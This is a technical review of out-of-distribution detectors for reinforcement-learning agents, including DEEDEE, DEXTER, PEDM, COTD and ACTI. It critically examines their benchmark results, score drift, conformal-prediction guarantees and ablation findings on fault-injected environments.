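The headline claim for DEEDEE is about 600 times less compute and about 5 points more accuracy. The compute figure compares training times on Pusher, where DEEDEE took about 2 seconds and DEXTER took 20 minutes. PEDM took 4 minutes, so DEEDEE trained about 110 times faster than PEDM. These times don't measure how fast each detector scores a new observation.

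The 5 points are a difference in average AUROC, and they too depend on the baseline and the suite:

| Suite | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARNO, CartPole and Reacher | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| ARNS, CartPole and Reacher | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Haider and colleagues, Pusher | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Haider and colleagues, Reacher | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

DEEDEE scores 5 points higher than DEXTER on ARNO and 9 points higher on ARNS, but no higher on the older disturbances. DEXTER's average in the last row is probably too high, because its two scores for changed body mass in Reacher are listed as 0.85 and 0.88, the same as for Pusher, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. The DEEDEE paper also states that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 ARNO tests, but its table shows PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82.

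### What the easy result says about the suites

A single feature was enough to match DEXTER on correlated noise. The mean alone gave an average AUROC of 0.74 on ARNS, compared with DEXTER's 0.70, and the similarity alone gave 0.82 on ARNO, compared with 0.81. *DEEDEE* takes this as a sign that many anomalies affect trajectories in similar ways. Why the method detects correlated noise without measuring autocorrelation is listed as an open question.

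Independent errors mostly cancel out over ten steps, so the window mean has variance 0.1V. Errors with a one-step correlation of 0.95 mostly have the same sign, so their mean has variance 0.85V. The window mean is therefore far more likely to take an extreme value after the onset. The similarity also changes, because the expected value of D falls from 18V to about 4V. In practice, the robot's movements also add to both features, which weakens the contrast.

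Detectors that look at only one step fail in these scenarios, as Nasvytis and colleagues intended, but a moving average reveals much of the change. The scenarios therefore leave open whether a detector needs anything more elaborate. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noise correlated across sensors. DEXTER and DEEDEE could both struggle with it because they process each sensor separately. If the errors of two sensors are normally independent and then become correlated, each sensor's own history looks the same as before.

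On Pusher, nine of DEEDEE's ten AUROCs lie between 0.83 and 0.85, whatever the type or severity of the disturbance. A simple step counter would also score about 0.83 in this kind of test. DEEDEE's scores may therefore reflect how far the episode has progressed more than the fault, so its tie with DEXTER on Pusher is weak evidence that either detector works there.

Simple window statistics came within 0.007 of DEXTER's AUROC in the better-controlled 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues. The case for a lightweight detector like DEEDEE is therefore stronger than the Pusher scores alone suggest. *DEEDEE* calls for harder benchmarks, including anomalies designed to deceive a detector.

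### Estimating how likely a transition is

DEXTER and DEEDEE avoid modelling the dynamics. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, also from 2025, returns to modelling them and claims a guarantee. It defines a transition as OOD if its probability differs between training and deployment. This definition is meant to cover both changed dynamics and states that the agent rarely visited.

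The paper's detector, COTD, uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one compresses the next state into a short code and reconstructs it, using the current state as context. The networks train on transitions from the original environment, so they should reconstruct common transitions accurately and rare ones poorly. COTD uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly signal. The networks don't take the action as an input because a fixed policy normally chooses it from the current state.

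COTD sets its threshold by a form of conformal prediction, a method that compares a new score with a sorted list of calibration scores:

1. Run the policy in the training environment for M steps.
2. Record the reconstruction errors of all N networks, which gives M × N errors, and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a value δ between 0 and 1, and take the error at position δ × M × N as the limit.
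4. During deployment, flag a transition as OOD if none of the N errors is below the limit.

The paper claims that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, so at δ = 0.05 the detector should catch at least 95% of OOD transitions.

### What the calibration can guarantee

Calibration on clean transitions makes the chance about δ that a given network's error on a new clean transition falls below the limit. This assumes that new clean errors behave like the calibration errors, with the same policy and a large, representative sample. Standard conformal prediction also requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but consecutive steps of an episode don't meet this condition. Because the calibration uses only clean transitions, it cannot by itself show how often the detector catches OOD ones.

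To conclude anything about detection from this, we must also assume that OOD transitions have larger errors than clean ones. That is often true, but not always. If a broken simulator freezes the lander in a familiar position, each next state equals the current one and may be unusually easy to reconstruct. All five errors could then fall below the limit, and COTD would miss the fault at every step.

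Using five networks weakens the claim further, because a small error from any one of them prevents an alarm. If OOD errors had the same distribution as clean ones and the five networks' errors were independent, the chance that all five exceed the limit at δ = 0.05 would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, instead of the claimed 95%.

At δ = 0.05, the limit is the 5th percentile of clean errors, so 95% of clean errors lie above it. COTD would therefore wrongly flag about 77% of clean transitions if the networks' errors were independent, and up to 95% if they rose and fell together. The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate. COTD uses several networks to reduce false positives, but each added network also makes it more likely to miss a real fault.

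Setting δ to 0.95 would make the detector more practical, since at most about 5% of clean transitions would trigger an alarm, but the guaranteed detection rate would also drop to 5%. Conformal methods normally limit false alarms without guaranteeing detection, because they use only clean data.

### Results on four environments

The researchers tested COTD on LunarLander, Ant, Pendulum and CartPole, with 2,000 episodes each. Half of the episodes were unaltered, a quarter had random changes to the physics, and a quarter had random disturbances of the actions. The baselines included two detectors based on value-network uncertainty, DropConnect and UBOOD. The AUROCs for changed physics were:

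| Environment | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER | DropConnect | UBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.581 | 0.548 | 0.583 |
| Ant | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.641 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.579 | 0.625 | 0.614 |
| CartPole | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.669 |

COTD clearly leads only on LunarLander. Some of the scores may be low because the test drew its settings from ranges that include the training value. Ant's torque, for example, varied between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, so some episodes labelled OOD had almost normal torque.

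For disturbed actions, the results were:

| Environment | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.809 | 0.663 | 0.733 |
| Ant | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.829 |
| Pendulum | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.814 |
| CartPole | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.779 |

DEXTER came first in three of the four environments. COTD did reasonably well on both kinds of change, whereas DEXTER was near chance on Ant's altered physics. COTD's AUROC, averaged over the two kinds, was the highest in every environment, though it led PEDM by only 0.015 on Ant.

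The paper's overall scores favour COTD more strongly, but they aren't all comparable. The scores for COTD, DropConnect and UBOOD include a test on rarely visited states, while those for PEDM and DEXTER don't. On that test, COTD scored 0.771 to 0.936. UBOOD nearly matched it on LunarLander (0.850 against 0.852) and beat it on Pendulum (0.823 against 0.797), so value-network uncertainty can still be useful when the state itself is unfamiliar.

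These results don't test the guarantee, because AUROC doesn't depend on the chosen limit. A direct test would fix δ and count how many OOD and clean transitions the detector flags.

The comparison also provides little evidence about ensembles of value networks, because its UBOOD baseline used Monte Carlo dropout rather than the bootstrapped heads that had done much better in Sedlmeier and colleagues' 2020 tests.

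## July 2026: separating detection from score drift

Many published AUROCs for faults that begin partway through an episode, including those of Nasvytis and colleagues, come from comparing late steps with early ones. A detector whose scores rise during an episode gets a good AUROC on such a test, even if the fault didn't cause the rise.

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew published in July 2026, measured how large this effect can be. One detector averaged an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared steps before and after the onset, but only 0.539 when they compared altered flights with undisturbed ones over the same time steps.

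Scores can drift upwards even without a fault. In their later study, Mittag and colleagues explain that a learned model's errors typically grow late in an episode, particularly near its end or when a body touches something. A lander's touchdown is probably harder to predict than the free flight before it.

### A detector that only counts

The step counter, which ignores the observations, gets an AUROC of about 0.83 when the onset is random and does even better when the onset is fixed. Suppose it outputs 0 to 499 on a flight with no fault, but every step from 166 onwards is labelled OOD. Every labelled step scores higher than every earlier one, so the within-episode AUROC is 1.

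Matched-time evaluation uses only the steps after the onset, from one run with the fault and one without. The counter outputs 166 to 499 in both runs, so its AUROC is 0.5.

OOD-RL-Bench always starts its faults at step 166, so drift can distort its within-episode scores more than those of Nasvytis and colleagues, who started faults at random steps. The fall from 0.901 to 0.539 is therefore not an estimate of the error in earlier studies.

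A similar problem had already appeared in time series anomaly detection. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, called it run-to-failure bias. Anomalies in popular datasets often come near the end of a recording, so a method that always points to the end can do well. This was one of four flaws that made them doubt much of the field's apparent progress.

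### One lander and nine changes

OOD-RL-Bench uses one trained LunarLander policy and flights of up to 500 steps. For each of nine kinds of change, Mittag and colleagues recorded 20 altered flights and scored them with eight detectors.

Two of the detectors use ensembles of dynamics models. PEDM measures prediction error, and the other measures ensemble disagreement. The remaining six are:

- **Time-series features:** the means, spreads and step-to-step differences of recent observations.
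- **Kernel density:** how rare a state is in clean data, without assuming that the data follows a bell curve.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** how far a state is from the clean average, taking into account how the readings vary together.
- **Autoencoder:** how badly a network reconstructs a state after compressing it.
- **CUSUM:** how far deviations from normal have built up over time.
- **Lyapunov divergence:** how quickly the flight separates from a similar stretch of clean flight.

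Each change has a severity σ between 0 and 1:

| Change | Effect after the onset | How it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise with σ times each reading's normal standard deviation | Edit to a stored flight |
| Feature dropout | Sets each reading to zero with probability 0.8σ at every step | Edit to a stored flight |
| Correlation break | Shuffles the values of some readings across time | Edit to a stored flight |
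| Regime switch | Shifts the readings by 2σ standard deviations and widens their spread | Edit to a stored flight |
| Observation delay | Shows an observation from up to 10 steps earlier | Edit to a stored flight |
| Stuck actuator | Repeats a held engine command with probability σ | Live flight |
| Dynamics scaling | Multiplies every change in the state by 1 + 1.5σ | Live flight |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Does the same, but only when the policy commands the main engine | Live flight |
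| Gradual drift | Raises the multiplier from 1 to 1 + 1.5σ over 200 steps | Live flight |

Researchers can add a detector to the framework by writing two functions, one that fits the detector to clean flights and one that returns a score for every step. The detector doesn't need access to the simulator. Mittag and colleagues also published the trained policy, the settings and the full results.

### Stored flights and live flights

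A sensor fault changes the readings but not the lander's physical state at that moment. Researchers can therefore record a clean flight and edit the readings afterwards, which takes little computation.

Editing a recorded flight doesn't work for a fault in the engines or the physics. If a stronger engine moves the craft twice as far in step 200, its position at step 201 is different, so the policy may choose another action, which changes every later step. If researchers edited only the movement at step 200, the later steps in the record could not have followed from it. OOD-RL-Bench therefore applies these faults in the simulator while the policy is flying the craft.

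The disadvantage of editing is that the policy never reacts to the corrupted readings. If the tilt sensor failed on a real craft, the policy would steer by a false tilt and might tip the craft over. In an edited record, the craft still lands normally and only the readings are wrong.

This could make a sensor fault either harder or easier to detect than it would be in flight. A real delay might cause the policy to overcorrect, and the resulting swings, which are missing from an edited record, could reveal the fault to a detector that looks for rare states. But an edited record also pairs corrupted observations with actions that the policy chose from clean ones. Such pairs are rare in the data used to train dynamics models, so the models' disagreement may rise for a reason that would not exist in flight.

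Mittag and colleagues intend the correlation break to imitate mixed-up sensor signals, but in its present form it could not occur in a live system. It shuffles readings across the whole period after the onset, so the reading at step 200 may be one the sensor would not produce until step 400.

The live changes also imitate physical faults only roughly. Dynamics scaling is meant to represent a change in mass, friction or engine power, none of which would alter the relation between velocity and distance. But if the simulator multiplies every change in position by 2.2, the craft moves much further than its velocity implies. A dynamics model could detect this mismatch without having learned anything about mass or engines.

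### Checking the detectors on clean flights

Mittag and colleagues measured drift directly by labelling every step from 166 onwards in clean flights as OOD. A detector whose scores don't drift should have an AUROC near 0.5 on this check.

Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812. PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, time-series features and CUSUM all scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The autoencoder was close to chance at 0.457. Kernel density scored 0.376, which means its scores tended to fall during a clean flight. A within-episode comparison would probably make this detector look worse than it is.

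The Lyapunov detector's score comes from the following formula. Here d₀ is the current distance to a similar state in clean data, and d_h is the distance between the two paths h steps later:

score = (1/H) Σ log(d_h / d₀), for h from 1 to H

If two paths start 0.1 apart and are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 apart over the next three steps, the score is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 ≈ 1.39. The published formula adds a small constant to each distance to prevent division by zero. Each step's score depends on later steps, so a live version would have to wait H steps to calculate it.

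The results don't explain why this score rises during a clean flight. One possibility is that a craft resting on the ground has an almost identical match in the clean data. Then d₀ would be nearly zero, and even a tiny movement would produce a large ratio.

The clean check also suggests a simple correction, which OOD-RL-Bench reports beside the main results:

adjusted AUROC = raw AUROC − AUROC on clean flights + 0.5

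For Lyapunov divergence, this gives 0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5 = 0.589, near the matched-time result of 0.539. For PEDM, it lowers a raw AUROC of 0.935 to about 0.77, below the matched-time result of 0.874. The adjustment can subtract too much because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Even if a fault pushed every score above all the clean ones, a detector with PEDM's drift would have an adjusted value of only about 0.83. Mittag and colleagues therefore use the adjusted value as a diagnostic and rank the detectors by matched-time AUROC.

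Drift seems to depend on the environment as well as the detector. When Mittag and colleagues repeated the clean check in their later study, eight of fifteen detectors separated the false labels. Ensemble disagreement, which had drifted in the July test, did not, and neither did DEXTER. DEXTER's result is some evidence that drift does not explain its odd results on weak and strong disturbances in 2024, but those came from CartPole and Reacher, which the later study did not include.

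Drift can also exaggerate the benefit of a design choice. In a pilot with one policy and within-episode scoring, giving a detector the agent's actions appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With matched-time scoring and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. Because the number of policies changed along with the scoring method, drift may not account for the whole reduction.

### What matching by time cannot remove

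Matched-time AUROC removes the advantage of drift, but drift can still lower the result because the calculation compares each of the 334 altered scores with all 334 clean scores, including those from different time steps.

Suppose a fault adds 100 to the step counter from the earlier example. The altered flight then scores higher than its clean twin at every step, so comparing only identical time steps would give an AUROC of 1. The matched-time AUROC is only about 0.75 because it also compares scores from different steps, and an altered score of 300 at step 200 is below the clean score of 400 at step 400. A detector could avoid this penalty by subtracting the average clean score for each time step, which is part of the method Mittag and colleagues proposed in November.

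Matching scores by time also doesn't ensure that the two craft are in the same situation. After a live fault, the clean craft might be resting on the pad at step 300 while the altered one is still in the air, and their scores may differ for that reason alone. Mittag and colleagues include such differences on purpose, since they are consequences of the fault. These differences are useful for raising an alarm but are weak evidence that the detector recognised the changed physics.

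### Prediction error beats disagreement

The table shows each detector's average over the nine changes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is measured at a 95% true-positive rate (TPR), and the delay is in steps, with a maximum of 334.

| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | FPR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
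| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM and ensemble disagreement both use several dynamics models, but their AUROCs differ by 0.154. Changing only the score also made a large difference in the 2023 test by Haider and colleagues, which is the cleaner comparison because it used the same ensemble for both scores. In OOD-RL-Bench, the advantage of prediction error remains after correcting for drift.

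PEDM's lead over time-series features is much smaller and depends on which changes are tested. On dynamics scaling, gradual drift, observation delay and action-dependent dynamics, PEDM averages 0.782 and time-series features 0.680. On the other five changes, PEDM averages 0.947 and time-series features 0.966. Time-series features, the simpler detector, could therefore have ranked first in a suite with more sensor faults.

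### Easy noise and difficult delays

The best detector for each change was:

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | FPR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Correlation break | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Feature dropout | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
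| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297.3 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326.1 |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 322.8 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |

The first four changes are so easy to detect that they can't show which good detector is better. Gaussian noise, for example, affects all eight readings, including the two that indicate leg contact. Those two should always be exactly 0 or 1, so one line of code that flags any other value, such as 0.07, would probably detect the noise. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if a single line of basic code can solve it, and they solved 316 of the 367 series in a popular Yahoo benchmark that way.

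The stuck actuator has a high AUROC but also a high false-positive rate, probably because the craft is still in a normal position just after the engine sticks. Kernel density took 45 steps on average to raise an alarm, but it can miss only about 17 of the 334 steps and still meet the 95% target. To catch the remaining early steps, the threshold must be so low that about half of the clean steps also exceed it.

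Observation delay is hard to detect because almost every recorded movement really happened. If the readings lag by five steps, the detector receives the states from steps 195 and 196 together with the action from step 200. PEDM can find an error only if this action differs from the one at step 195, which produced the movement. If the policy fired the same engine at both steps, the transition is indistinguishable from one in a clean flight.

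Action-dependent dynamics change the physics only when the policy commands the main engine, so the labels limit the possible score, as they do with Danesh and Fern's intermittent wind. If this happened on 27% of steps, a detector that caught all of them and treated the others as clean would have an AUROC of 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.635. PEDM's 0.636 could therefore mean that it caught nearly every altered transition, or that it caught some of them and also noticed later effects. Scoring the altered steps separately would distinguish these two explanations. In November, Mittag and colleagues excluded this change from LunarLander because at least one policy triggered it too rarely or too often.

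### Why the best ranking gave late alarms

PEDM had the highest average AUROC and the longest average delay, 272 of the 334 available steps. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data, while most other detectors used a high percentile of the clean scores.

The step counter shows how this can happen. Its highest clean score is 499. If a fault adds 100 from step 166, the altered score first exceeds 499 at step 400, so the alarm comes 234 steps late. Matched-time evaluation compares altered scores with clean scores from the same part of the flight, but a fixed threshold has to allow for the highest clean score from the whole flight.

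A single unusual clean transition, perhaps a hard touchdown, can have the same effect. PEDM's average delay was at least 115 steps on every change, including the one it separated best, where its false-positive rate at 95% TPR was only 0.008.

A short detection delay can be equally misleading. Time-series features raised the first alarm fastest for delayed observations, after 73 steps. But their AUROC on that change was 0.533, so they would probably have raised an alarm about as soon on a clean flight. CUSUM was the fastest on action-dependent dynamics, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470.

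### How severity changes the score

Mittag and colleagues also tested PEDM on dynamics scaling at five severities, with 20 flights at each:

| Severity | Multiplier | AUROC | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The main result for this change, 0.927, matches the last row, where every movement is more than twice its normal size. At a 15% increase, PEDM did only moderately better than chance. The sweep does not include the policy's return, so it's unclear whether the weaker changes would endanger the craft and need an alarm.

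Even at the rates in the last row, most alarms would be false if OOD steps were rare. This test has equal numbers of clean and OOD steps, so a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 17% mean that about 85% of alarms are correct. If only one step in 1,000 were OOD, about 0.6% of alarms would be correct. OOD-RL-Bench also reports AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, but calculates it on the same balanced data. Its average of 0.851 for PEDM therefore doesn't show how often an alarm would be correct in ordinary operation.

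### One policy in one environment

Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the framework, not a comprehensive comparison of detectors. They acknowledge that the live faults are specific to LunarLander and would need new settings in other environments. The detectors scored each flight after it had finished, so the experiment did not test a complete system that raises an alarm and switches to a fallback.

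Matched-time evaluation is possible only in testing, because a craft in operation has no undisturbed run with the same seed to compare against. Its detector still needs a threshold that works without that comparison.

The confidence intervals come from resampling the episodes of a single policy, so they can't show whether PEDM would still come first with a different policy, even in LunarLander.

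## November 2026: fifteen detectors in six environments

In November, Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on 60 policies. The top three were all versions of their own new detector, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), whose main version had an average AUROC of 0.958. PEDM, which had come first in July on a single LunarLander policy, came fourth with an average of 0.917.

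ACTI compares how well a transition can be predicted forwards and backwards in time. However, in the study's control experiment, a version without the backward prediction did about as well, and most of the measured gain came from averaging scores over 20 steps.

### Sixty policies

The six environments are LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout from the MinAtar suite. Observations range from six numbers in Acrobot to 45 in Humanoid, except in Breakout, where they are images.

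Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment from different random seeds and kept all of them regardless of performance. For each policy they recorded 90 clean episodes: 30 for fitting the detectors, 20 for measuring how scores normally change during an episode, 20 for setting the alarm threshold and 20 for testing. Faults began a third of the way through each episode and lasted until the end.

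Mittag and colleagues treat each policy as one observation. To compare two detectors, they calculate the difference between the detectors' scores for each policy. If the detectors were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. They therefore randomly flip the signs of the differences many times and count how often the average is at least as large as the real one.

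Before seeing any detector results, they named three comparisons to test this way: ACTI against PEDM, a version without actions, and a version without the backward model. The resulting confidence intervals are narrow (0.953 to 0.963 for ACTI's average). The intervals reflect how much results vary between policies, but not how ACTI would do in a seventh environment or on a new kind of fault.

### Fixing the severities first

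The gap between two detectors can depend on the strength of the fault. At the weakest of the study's five severity levels, ACTI's AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. At the strongest levels, the gap was about 0.01 to 0.02. Researchers who chose the severities after seeing such results could make ACTI's lead look large or negligible.

Mittag and colleagues avoided this by choosing severities before running any detector:

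1. They ran a pilot policy with each fault at many severity settings, using 20 random seeds.
2. They measured how much the fault changed the recorded data, for example the distance between the altered states and those of a clean run with the same seed.
3. They fitted a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall as severity increases.
4. They chose five settings that produced about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect.

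They rejected a fault in a given environment if its effect clearly shrank at higher settings, if it didn't produce five distinct levels, or if strong settings made the simulation unstable. They also rejected faults that depend on a particular action if the triggering condition occurred on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of clean steps for any of the five policies they checked.

The five levels are relative to each fault's maximum, so the 20% level of sensor noise may be harmless while the 20% level of a stuck motor makes a robot fall. The levels also measure changes in the data rather than in the policy's return, so they don't show which faults needed an alarm.

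### What the main ranking leaves out

Nine kinds of fault in six environments make 54 combinations, of which 39 qualified:

| Fault | Where it qualified |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, feature dropout, regime switch, stuck actuator | All six environments |
| Correlation break | All except Acrobot |
| Dynamics scaling, gradual drift | LunarLander, Acrobot, Breakout |
| Observation delay | LunarLander, Breakout |
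| Action-dependent dynamics | Acrobot, Breakout |

The main ranking uses only the four faults in the top row. The original plan required at least six, but Mittag and colleagues lowered the minimum to four after the screening and before testing any detector.

Three of these four faults are edits to recorded observations, so the policy never reacts to them. Only the stuck actuator affects a live run. No fault in the main ranking changes the physics, and no physics change qualified on HalfCheetah, Ant or Humanoid. An average AUROC of 0.958 therefore mostly reflects how well a detector finds corrupted observations.

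The selection also affects how the detectors rank. On LunarLander, the simple time-series features scored 0.913 in the main ranking and PEDM scored 0.885. But when a fault scaled the lander's movements, PEDM scored higher, with 0.790 against 0.723.

### How ACTI works

Prediction error can be high even on a clean step if that step is hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues hoped that a model running backwards in time would have high error on the same steps, so that subtracting one error from the other would cancel the part due to ordinary difficulty. The idea came from statistical physics, where fluctuation theorems compare the probability of a sequence of events with that of the same sequence in reverse.

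ACTI uses two small neural networks, both trained on clean episodes. The forward network receives the current state and action and predicts the change to the next state. The reverse network receives the next state and the same action and predicts the change back to the current state.

ACTI converts each network's error into a log-likelihood, which is high when the error is small by that network's usual standards. For a state with one number, an error e and a usual error size σ, it is:

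log q = −e² / (2σ²) − log σ + constant

The contrast is the forward log-likelihood minus the reverse one:

iₜ = log q_forward − log q_reverse

ACTI then measures how unusual this contrast is for that point in the episode. If m(t) is the average contrast at time step t in clean episodes, and d(t) is its standard deviation:

zₜ = |iₜ − m(t)| / d(t)

The anomaly score is the average of the last 20 values of z. None of this requires future observations beyond the next state.

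Suppose both networks have a usual error of 0.1, and at this time step m is 0.3 and d is 0.5. On a clean step, the forward error is 0.05 and the reverse error is 0.10. The contrast is −0.125 + 0.5 = 0.375, so z is 0.15. After a fault, the errors are 0.4 and 0.3. The contrast drops to −8 + 4.5 = −3.5, and z rises to 7.6.

If z averages 0.8 on clean steps, one faulty step raises the 20-step average to only 1.14, and three raise it to 1.82. With a threshold of 1.5, the alarm would go off on the third faulty step, and a one-step fault would not set it off. This has little effect on ACTI's results in the study because every fault lasts until the end of the episode.

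The subtraction can also hide a fault. If both errors in the example rose to 0.4, the contrast would be zero and z would be only 0.6, even though both networks' errors were four times their usual size.

### The backward model adds nothing measurable

The control ACTI-Forward drops the reverse network and uses only the forward log-likelihood. It has the same network design as ACTI and calibrates and averages its scores in the same way. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower than the control's, which was not a statistically significant difference (95% interval −0.004 to 0.001). Any benefit from the reverse network is therefore probably tiny.

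ACTI-Forward raised its alarm 2.2 steps sooner than ACTI, and its AUPRC was 0.004 higher. Both differences were significant. A version with only the reverse network also had nearly the same AUROC as ACTI. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler ACTI-Forward over ACTI, the detector they had set out to test.

They suggest two reasons for the result. Calibrating at each time step may already remove much of the ordinary prediction difficulty that the subtraction was meant to cancel. The two networks also learn from the same transitions and actions, so their errors may be too closely related for the second network to add much information.

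The study also measured the effect of other design choices:

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrate at each time step instead of once overall | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Give the networks the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Add the reverse network to ACTI-Forward | −0.002 | +2.2 |
| Add a measure of how unusual the state and action are | −0.001 | +4.7 |

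The figures in the first two rows come from the middle severity level only, and the others from all five.

Averaging scores over several steps can help a lot when a fault is weak but persistent. If the fault raises a normally distributed score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC for single steps is about 0.64. Averaging 20 independent scores reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and raises the AUROC to about 0.94. The gain is smaller in a real episode because consecutive scores are correlated.

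Calibration by time step assumes that step 300 of one episode resembles step 300 of another. This may hold for a lander that always starts its descent at step 0, but a machine that runs continuously has no such starting point.

### Was the comparison with PEDM fair?

PEDM scored each transition separately, without the 20-step average or the calibration by time step. At the middle severity, ACTI's AUROC was 0.969 with the average and 0.929 without it. PEDM's mean AUROC over the four stronger levels was about 0.94, so ACTI without averaging was probably no better than PEDM.

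No one has yet tested PEDM with ACTI's calibration and averaging. The test would need no new training, since both steps operate on scores that PEDM already produces. Without that test, ACTI's lead of 0.041 shows that the full method beat PEDM as published, but not that ACTI's networks capture more about the fault.

### One network or several

The comparison includes two detectors built on ensembles and one built on a single ordinary forward model, none of which uses ACTI's calibration or averaging. The single model outputs one prediction of the next state, and its score is the size of the error. These are the AUROCs in the main ranking:

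| Environment | ACTI | PEDM | Single forward model | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.934 | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.829 |
| Acrobot | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.823 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.951 | 0.905 |
| Ant | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.912 |
| Humanoid | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Breakout | 0.909 | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.808 |
| Average | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.864 |

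The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. The disagreement detector has exactly five times as many parameters as the single model in every environment, so it almost certainly consists of five networks, each the size of the single model. It still scored 0.047 lower than the single model, which, unlike the disagreement detector, compares its predictions with what happened next.

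PEDM's average AUROC was only 0.006 higher than the single model's, although PEDM has about 17 times as many parameters. It did better than the single model on the three robots and slightly worse in the other environments. ACTI-Forward also uses one forward network, and its average AUROC works out at about 0.960. Processing one network's errors better therefore raised the average by about 0.049, roughly eight times as much as replacing the network with PEDM did.

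These differences may not come from ensemble size alone, because PEDM also predicts a range of outcomes and scores the closest of many samples. Running PEDM with one, two and five networks, with everything else unchanged, would be a cleaner test.

The study also says nothing about the ensembles that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro recommended in 2021, because none of the fifteen detectors uses value-network uncertainty.

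### Physics changes give a different answer

For changes to the physics, the best evidence comes from the eight combinations that qualified outside the main ranking. Here the choice between PEDM and a single model matters much more:

| Environment and change | PEDM | Single forward model | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, dynamics scaling | 0.790 | 0.686 | 0.536 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.526 |
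| Acrobot, dynamics scaling | 0.948 | 0.868 | 0.587 |
| Acrobot, gradual drift | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.563 |
| Acrobot, action-dependent dynamics | 0.622 | 0.565 | 0.512 |
| Breakout, dynamics scaling | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.843 |
| Breakout, gradual drift | 0.667 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Breakout, action-dependent dynamics | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.519 |

PEDM led the single model by 0.057 to 0.104 on LunarLander and Acrobot, compared with 0.006 in the main ranking. Even without averaging, it narrowly beat ACTI on LunarLander's gradual drift, 0.729 to 0.724. Anyone who dropped PEDM because of the main ranking could do worse at detecting these faults.

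Disagreement was close to chance in the same five tests, as its formula predicts.

The order changed in Breakout, where disagreement beat PEDM on dynamics scaling and gradual drift, probably because these faults immediately produced unusual observations. A detector that only measures the distance from the average clean state scored 0.835 on dynamics scaling, so the fault could be detected without a model of the physics. Mittag and colleagues note that their Breakout faults alter what the agent observes rather than the full state of the game, which makes them a less exact imitation of changed physics.

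Observation delay on LunarLander is hard to detect without the agent's actions, because it shows up only as a mismatch between observations and actions. ACTI scored about 0.68 and PEDM 0.733, but ACTI without actions scored 0.517, close to chance. The average gain from using actions is only 0.010 because the four faults in the main ranking are mostly visible without them.

### Breakout and the direction of the contrast

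MinAtar draws Breakout on a 10 by 10 grid with four layers, one for each type of object. Four consecutive frames give 1,600 pixels, each either 0 or 1. Mittag and colleagues converted them into 128 numbers, each a sum of all the pixels with fixed random weights, and used these numbers as the input to every detector.

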